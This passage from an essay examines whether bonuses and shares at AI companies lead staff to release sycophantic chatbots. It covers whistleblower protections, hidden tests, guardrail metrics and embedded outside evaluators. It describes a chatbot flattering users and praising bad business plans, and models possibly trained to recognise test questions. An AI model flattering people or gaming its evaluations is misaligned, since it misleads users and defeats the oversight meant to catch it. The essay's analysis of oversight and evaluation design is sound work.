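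Former employees often point to competition. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left leading AI companies, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both justified moving fast by calling their rivals more dangerous. Timing could help separate the effect of competition from that of pay. Competition should speed up releases after a rival's launch, while bonuses should make changes that raise the metric bunch up just before the bonus is calculated, as software deals and AI queries did in the studies of other workers. OpenAI's "code red" came soon after Google released Gemini 3, and no report mentions a new bonus plan at the time, so competition explains it better. Over a longer period the two are harder to separate, because a company that is losing users may well tie bonuses to user growth.

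Staff may also believe in the metric. Someone who thinks return visits show that a chatbot is useful will behave much like someone whose bonus depends on them, as long as the number is rising. The two should behave differently once they see evidence against the metric. A company could test this by showing the same evidence to staff whose pay depends on the metric and staff whose pay doesn't, and comparing how many in each group change their minds. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days and promised to listen more to its testers, which fits an honest mistake, but a company worried about bad publicity might have done the same. Pay could also strengthen belief in the metric, since it is easy to trust a number that has raised your pay.

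Finally, users may want a flattering chatbot. They preferred the April update in tests, and some protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. This is good evidence of demand, though other users hated the April update. A company could learn more by letting people choose how blunt their chatbot should be. If most choose flattery, user demand is enough to explain a flattering default. If most choose bluntness and the company keeps the flattering default anyway, there must be another reason, possibly pay.

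Training can account for the flattery in the April update, and good test results can account for its release. Pay isn't needed to explain either, but that doesn't show it had no effect.

### What $5 million in shares is worth

The case for blaming pay seems simpler with company shares, because almost everyone who holds them has a stake in the company's growth. Business Insider reports that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay.

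Suppose an engineer has $5 million in shares of a company worth $500 billion, or one hundred-thousandth of the company. A release that adds 0.1% to the company's value is worth $500 million to shareholders as a whole and $5,000 to her. The $5,000 overstates her incentive to keep quiet, because it assumes that the release depends on her. If her objection has a one in ten chance of stopping the release, keeping quiet is worth $500 to her on average. By comparison, a good performance rating could easily be worth more than $10,000.

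Shares could still shape what a whole workforce tolerates. Most decisions about a model are small, but some could change the value of the company:

| Invented event | Effect on the company's value | Effect on her shares |
|---|---|---|
| A popular release | +0.1% | +$5,000 |
| An embarrassing disclosure | −1% | −$50,000 |
| Giving up a strategy of rapid growth | −20% | −$1,000,000 |

She has little financial reason to oppose one correction to the model, but a strong one to oppose a change of strategy. Her colleagues' shares matter too. If 2,000 of them hold as much as she does, an embarrassing disclosure costs them $100 million in total, and she still has to work with them. People who dislike the strategy may also leave, while those who are comfortable with it stay and collect more shares. All of this can happen without anyone calculating what a particular release is worth.

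Research on accounting fraud provides some evidence for this. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options in the years when they misreported their finances. These grants averaged 2.49% of the company's shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that had not misreported. Among the misreporting companies, those without a whistleblower had granted 2.44%, compared with 1.37% at those with one.

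Call and colleagues conclude that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing. In a discussion of their paper, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted more research to rule out other explanations. One possible explanation is that a company whose false accounts make it look successful may be hiring and granting options freely for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing.

Shares could also have the opposite effect, because a long-term owner loses money if a fraud grows until it ruins the company. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument, but also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock made whistleblowing less likely. The type of share may therefore matter, since an engineer who can sell next month has less reason to worry about damage that will appear in three years.

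Misreporting is also a poor analogy for a flattering chatbot. Exposing a fraud can destroy much of a company's value at once, while fixing flattery might lose it a few percent of its users, so the pressure to keep quiet about flattery should be weaker. But flattery is usually legal, so the engineer has no crime to report and needn't fear prosecution if she does nothing.

### Rich researchers who objected

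Wealth in company shares does not seem to have reliably kept AI researchers quiet in 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for talent had pushed pay for top researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some of the best paid repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Staff also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers, but the company said that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies.

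In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on making models more capable, resigned from Anthropic after four months and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, publicly wondered for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

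These protests are good evidence that even a lot of money doesn't silence everybody, but they are weaker evidence about performance pay, because higher pay isn't necessarily a stronger incentive. A researcher who already has $50 million loses very little of it if she wins an argument and the company loses some users as a result. She can also find another job quickly, because people with her skills are scarce. An engineer who earns much less and needs this year's bonus to pay a mortgage may be far less free to argue. The protesters were also objecting mainly to the speed of development, safety practices and politics. None of these reports describes a dispute over a usage metric or how it affects bonuses.

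Even researchers who are hard to replace can lose their jobs. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident.

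The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But the three also said that OpenAI's messages about the firings had made colleagues more afraid to disagree openly, which could happen whatever the real reason for the firings was. That fear could also explain why employees stayed silent, regardless of how their bonuses were calculated. At Wells Fargo, too, many employees had feared for their jobs more than they had wanted the bonus.

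### What insiders can tell us

Employees know things about a company that outsiders can't find out, but few of them see both how people are paid and how the company decides which model to release. An engineer knows her own bonus and what her manager praised in her review, but usually not how the company rated the people who chose the model. Someone in the release meeting hears the arguments but can only guess at the motives behind them. For example, Frances Haugen had notes on a decision at Facebook, but only a theory about why bonuses might have influenced it.

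The people who speak publicly are also not a random sample of employees. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Safety researchers are well placed to describe a danger that their employer ignored, but they may know little about how the company pays its product team. Employees are less likely to call a journalist if they think the bonus system works well or if they worry about their shares.

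Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024. Six of the seven who gave their names were former employees. The seventh, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

A speaker's later job can also affect how far to trust their account. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court that Sam Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of some company practices. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. That is a reason for caution, but it also meant he no longer depended on OpenAI for his salary.

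Contracts can keep people from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. That is about 400 times what the engineer with $5 million in shares would gain from a popular release, so the threat of losing shares is a much stronger reason to keep quiet than the possible gain is to favor one version of a model.

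After Vox's report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested shares and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where it had also promised not to criticize the employee. Their earlier silence is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

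Altman said he had not known about the provision on canceling shares. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them, which cast doubt on that claim. The documents are strong evidence of what the company could do to its former employees, but weaker evidence of what Altman knew, because people sign things they haven't read. Similarly, a bonus plan can show that pay depended on daily users, but not that anyone had the bonus in mind when they approved a model.

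### Which disclosures the law protects

The "right to warn" letter asked companies to stop punishing employees for criticism about risks, to let them raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to protect those who went public after other routes had failed. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

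California has since passed a law, SB 53, that partly does this. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees can report violations of the law, including false statements by large developers about catastrophic risks. Employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve certain weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

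The hypothetical engineer who finds that her chatbot praises terrible business plans would probably get no protection from these rules, even if her manager told her to wait until bonuses were paid to fix it. The law doesn't list flattery among the dangers it covers, and delaying a fix to protect a bonus isn't necessarily illegal. A contractor would have even less protection, because the law covers only employees. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large AI developer, though an employee can also sue for damages.

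The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more, protecting employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer who had evidence that a chatbot was worsening users' delusions would have a much better case. If the company punished her, she could get her job back with double the pay she had lost, and no contract could waive these rights. But the bill protects reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company, not to journalists. It also doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR, so it's unclear whether it would have helped Korbak.

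In June 2026 senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft, also has a section on retaliation. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The directive also protects their relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI considers important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Even so, an engineer in Europe would need reason to believe that the company had broken a rule, and a bonus that rewards the wrong thing does not by itself break one.

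### Records that would settle the question

Most of the missing evidence probably exists in company files. Four kinds would be especially useful:

- Bonus formulas for the people who set training rewards and choose versions, including any weight on votes, return visits or daily users.
- Performance reviews and promotion files, both for people who raised the metric and for people who delayed a release or lowered the metric to fix a problem.
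- Release records that show the test results, the reviewers' objections, the date and who made the decision.
- Records of share grants, with the dates on which employees could keep or sell them.

The first two would show whether a company had a shared metric and how strong the incentive was. Someone would have to match both with the release records to learn whether the incentive changed the models.

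Suppose a company has two chatbot teams, and each releases 60% of the versions that reviewers object to. The company stops paying one team on daily users and leaves the other team's bonus alone. A year later, the first team releases 35% of the versions reviewers object to, and the second releases 55%. The second team's 5-point drop is a rough estimate of how far the first team's rate would have fallen anyway, so the change in pay accounts for about 20 of the first team's 25 points. If each team had only ten disputed versions a year, luck could easily produce a gap of that size, but a company that tests hundreds of small changes would have much better data. Facebook could have made this kind of comparison in 2019 if it had introduced its bonus change one team at a time.

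Sometimes a much smaller record would be enough. If someone had written to colleagues asking them to hold a fix until after bonuses were paid, that message would be strong evidence that pay affected that one release, whatever the statistics showed.

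## Which arrangements leave staff free to correct a bad metric?

An engineer who notices in October that her chatbot flatters people can lose money by fixing it, even if nobody wants to punish her. Suppose every 1% of daily users adds $1,000 to her January bonus. If the fix reduces daily users by 4%, she loses $4,000. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* tells staff to speak up about anything that "feels off" and bans retaliation against those who do so in good faith. A rule like that would not help her, because the bonus formula cuts her pay automatically.

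A company can shrink her loss, or it can give the decision to someone who doesn't bear it.

### Paying less for the number

The most direct remedy is a smaller bonus. If the bonus is $250 for each 1% of daily users, the fix costs the engineer $1,000, and on a flat salary it costs her nothing. When the Chinese medical-device company halved its quota for AI queries, most of the queries that disappeared were waste, so an employer can sometimes relax a target without losing much useful work.

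The British drugmaker GSK went further. In 2011 it stopped basing its American sales representatives' pay on their individual sales, and it later extended the policy worldwide. It judged them instead on things like scientific knowledge and service to doctors. In 2019 it brought back individual sales targets for some representatives who sold specialist medicines, partly to compete for experienced staff. GSK changed the rules for whole countries at once, so we can't tell from its experience how much the advice to doctors improved or how many sales the company lost.

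A metric can also keep affecting how staff are judged after it is removed from the bonus formula. After Facebook dropped user growth from its company-wide bonus factor in 2019, engagement still counted in individual reviews. A director at the chatbot company who checks daily users every morning will probably remember whose work increased them. Reviewers would need other criteria, such as whether an engineer's experiments were sound and whether she found problems early. Those judgments take longer and leave more room for favoritism.

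### Judging the work later

Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested the timing of rewards in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Each participant ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, price and recipe. All of them started with a letter from the previous manager, which described a fairly profitable way to run the stand in the business district. Another location was much better, but only for someone who also changed the price and recipe, so experimenting usually lost money at first. Ederer and Manso varied how they paid people:

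| Pay | Participants at the best location in the final period |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | about 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | about 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods only | about 80% |

People on ordinary performance pay did worst because they stuck with what already worked. Those on a fixed wage explored more but kept less careful records of what they had tried, which suggests they put in less effort. In another version, people explored less when they could lose the stand halfway through for poor early profits.

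Profit was exactly what the experimenters wanted people to earn, so nobody could cheat the metric. The results support giving people time to try things that may fail, but they can't show whether extra time helps people fix a bad metric.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, has adopted a similar idea for some of its researchers. In January 2025 Chinese media reported that it had set up Seed Edge, a program for long-term AI research, with its own computing power and longer review periods than usual. These reports are evidence of the review policy, but not of its results. Because the program is for basic research, it probably does little for the engineers who choose which version of Doubao to release.

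A longer period helps the invented engineer only if flattery eventually drives users away. If the fix loses 4% of users in the first year but leaves the chatbot 2% ahead in the second, she loses $2,000 over two years instead of $4,000 in one. If users never tire of flattery, the second year costs her another $4,000.

### Holding back part of the pay

Banks have tried to deal with harm that takes years to appear by delaying bonuses. A bank withholds part of a bonus for several years and cancels it if losses or misconduct are discovered. It can also use a clawback to recover money it has already paid. In 2015, Britain began requiring banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for seven years. In 2016 and 2017, long after improper sales had begun at the American bank Wells Fargo, it recovered or canceled about $69 million of pay for John Stumpf, its former chief executive, and about $67 million for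 Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branches.

Research on delayed pay is not very encouraging. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper asked more than 200 loan officers in India to judge real loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers who earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. When the researchers delayed payment by three months, the improvement shrank. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), a theoretical paper by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, concludes that a moderate compulsory delay makes bankers manage risk better only under certain conditions, and that a very long one backfires.

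Clawback also gives staff a new reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. Suppose the chatbot company holds back $10,000 of each bonus for two years and cancels it if a release turns out to have harmed users. An engineer who discovers that her own change caused the flattery loses $10,000 by reporting it. If she says nothing and there is a 30% chance that someone else finds out, she loses $3,000 on average. The company would therefore have to let people who promptly report their own mistakes keep their bonuses, and cancel bonuses only for those who hid something.

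### Limits on what a release may worsen

A company can keep its main metric and forbid any release that worsens certain other numbers, which engineers often call guardrail metrics. Tatiana Xifara's *Designing Experimentation Guardrails* (2021) describes Airbnb's system, which flags experiments that appear to harm another team's important metric. The teams must then discuss the experiment before it launches. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month. After discussion, about 80% of these launched and five a month did not. The guardrails therefore stopped some changes, but Xifara's figures don't show whether the right ones launched.

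The chatbot team could set a limit on how often its model states something false. One difficulty is cost, because votes are free but somebody has to check facts. If the present version makes false claims in 5% of its answers, the team would have to check about 23,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of showing, at the customary 5% error level, that a new one is no more than half a percentage point worse. This calculation assumes that the two versions are equally accurate.

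Small losses can also add up. Suppose the company allows each monthly release to add half a percentage point to the rate of false claims. After twelve releases, the rate could rise from 5% to 11% without any release exceeding the limit. Comparing every candidate with the same baseline, last January's version, would prevent this.

### Tests the team never sees

Engineers find it much harder to train a model toward questions they have never seen. A team elsewhere in the company could keep a private set of conversations, including some about terrible business plans, and test every candidate model on it before release.

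Public tests sometimes stay reliable even when people compete to score well on them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019), compared public and hidden scores in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a data science website, and found little sign that contestants had tailored their models to the public data. Language models give more reason for concern. When Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote problems to match a popular test of grade-school mathematics, some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

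A hidden test becomes less reliable the more it is used. Suppose it has 400 questions, and the team submits 20 equally good versions of a model that each answer about 80% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best score will be nearly four points too high on average, just by luck. To limit this, the testers could tell the team only whether a version passed. But engineers can hardly fix a failure they know nothing about, and the testers must replace every example they reveal.

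Who owns the test also matters. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch was holding back.

### Reviewers who can refuse

Somebody still has to act on a bad result. The testers who disliked the tone of OpenAI's April 2025 update could only advise, and executives released it. OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, but a vague unease about tone would probably never have reached it.

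Banks offer some evidence that independent reviewers help. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk managers, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may be more willing to hire powerful risk officers, so the officers may not explain the whole difference.

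A veto can make a reviewer too cautious, because people will blame her for approving a harmful model but will hardly notice if she delays a good one. If she only advises, executives can ignore her without consequence. One compromise is to let an executive overrule her only by sending the board a signed note with the reasons. The chatbot company would also have to pay its reviewers the same whether they approve or object, and someone other than the head of the product should decide their raises.

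### Outsiders with a desk in the building

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development or depend on the company's procedures. This argument applies to flattery. Someone who has only the finished chatbot can measure how much it flatters, but cannot find out whether an engineer spotted the problem earlier and her manager told her to wait. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind a model and speak directly to employees.

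Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

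An assessment that METR published three weeks later, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much redaction can matter. For this one, Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

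METR could still disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee who depended on Anthropic for a bonus might have found that conclusion harder to publish.

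OpenAI's terms are tighter, though they have loosened since 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and its sample contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

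Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. If the invented chatbot company adopted these terms, its board could learn about a flattering version of the chatbot that the evaluators had caught before release, but the public would not.

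The rules on assessors talking to staff matter most for questions about pay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

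So an engineer whose manager had told her to delay a fix until after bonuses would have to tell her employer before she could discuss it properly with an assessor. The manager's message would probably be on Slack. The assessors are also looking for other things, since OpenAI's four projects concern topics such as deception, sabotage and monitoring, and none of the published descriptions mentions staff pay or daily users.

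The evaluators need income too. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

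An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports pooled funding. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked part of their work (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the money may explain only part of the improvement.

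An evaluator's independence depends on more than fees. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The second objection is hard to answer, since a company that invites evaluators in can also end their access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute. The evaluators' announced terms include no power to stop a release, so they can only make a bad decision more embarrassing.

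### Paying people for safety

If paying staff on one metric draws their attention away from safety, a company might also pay them for safety. Microsoft did this after a US government review blamed the company's avoidable errors for a 2023 break-in to officials' email. In May 2024 it announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on its security plans. The following month its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses would depend on security. Microsoft also made security a priority in every employee's review.

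The executives' pay formula is documented, although the board's compensation committee uses its judgment to set the score within it. It is hard to say how strong the incentive was. Satya Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the security failures and received $5.2 million, about half what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, mostly because of stock.

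Safety scores are also proxy metrics, and they can be poor ones. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of its owner, Transocean. Part of Transocean's executive bonus depended on safety, measured by the rate of recorded incidents and their potential severity. Both measures looked good company-wide, and Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". After a public outcry, its executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. A count of incidents gives little weight to one catastrophe, and it can also fall because people stop reporting them.

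The chatbot company could easily repeat the mistake by paying engineers to reduce praise for bad business plans. If its test contains 80 bad plans and 20 good ones, a model that condemns all 100 gets a perfect score for avoiding flattery but is useless to the 20 people with good plans. Counting both praise for bad plans and criticism of good ones as errors fixes this problem. Engineers might still teach the model to recognize plans that look like test questions, so the people who write and run the test should not share in the bonus.

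### Would the best people leave?

The strongest argument against most of this is that performance pay works. Safelite's piece rates made installers faster and attracted better ones, and a company that gives up performance pay may lose both advantages. In the simple pay model described earlier, a smaller bonus reduces useful work along with gaming. AI companies also compete hard for researchers. Britain shortened the delay on senior bankers' bonuses to four years in 2025, partly to help its banks compete.

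A company can weaken an incentive without cutting average pay. Suppose engineers at the chatbot company earn a salary of $300,000 and an average bonus of $40,000. The company could instead pay everyone $340,000. An engineer who had expected a $70,000 bonus would then lose $30,000 and may well leave. Her departure is a real loss if she earned her bonuses by building better models, but users may be better off without her if she earned them by finding new ways to win votes. The number of daily users alone can't show which she did, though expert ratings of her past releases might.

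The effect on effort is harder to dismiss, since Ederer and Manso's participants also seemed to try less hard on a fixed wage. But engineers care about their reputations and often about the work itself, and the simple model leaves out both. A company can also keep strong bonuses for engineers whose metrics are hard to game, such as the speed of the chatbot's answers.

For the rest of the team, the company could move the bonus into salaries and have a few reviewers, whose pay the product's managers don't control, run the hidden test on every candidate. Releasing a version that flatters users more than last January's model would need a signed decision from the chief executive. The engineer would then lose no pay for her October fix, and a flattering version would be less likely to reach users. If one did, fixing it would still lose the company 4% of its users, and the chief executive would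 still own shares. If the chief executive decides that keeping those users matters more than honesty, the reviewers can only make sure that the board has that decision in writing.
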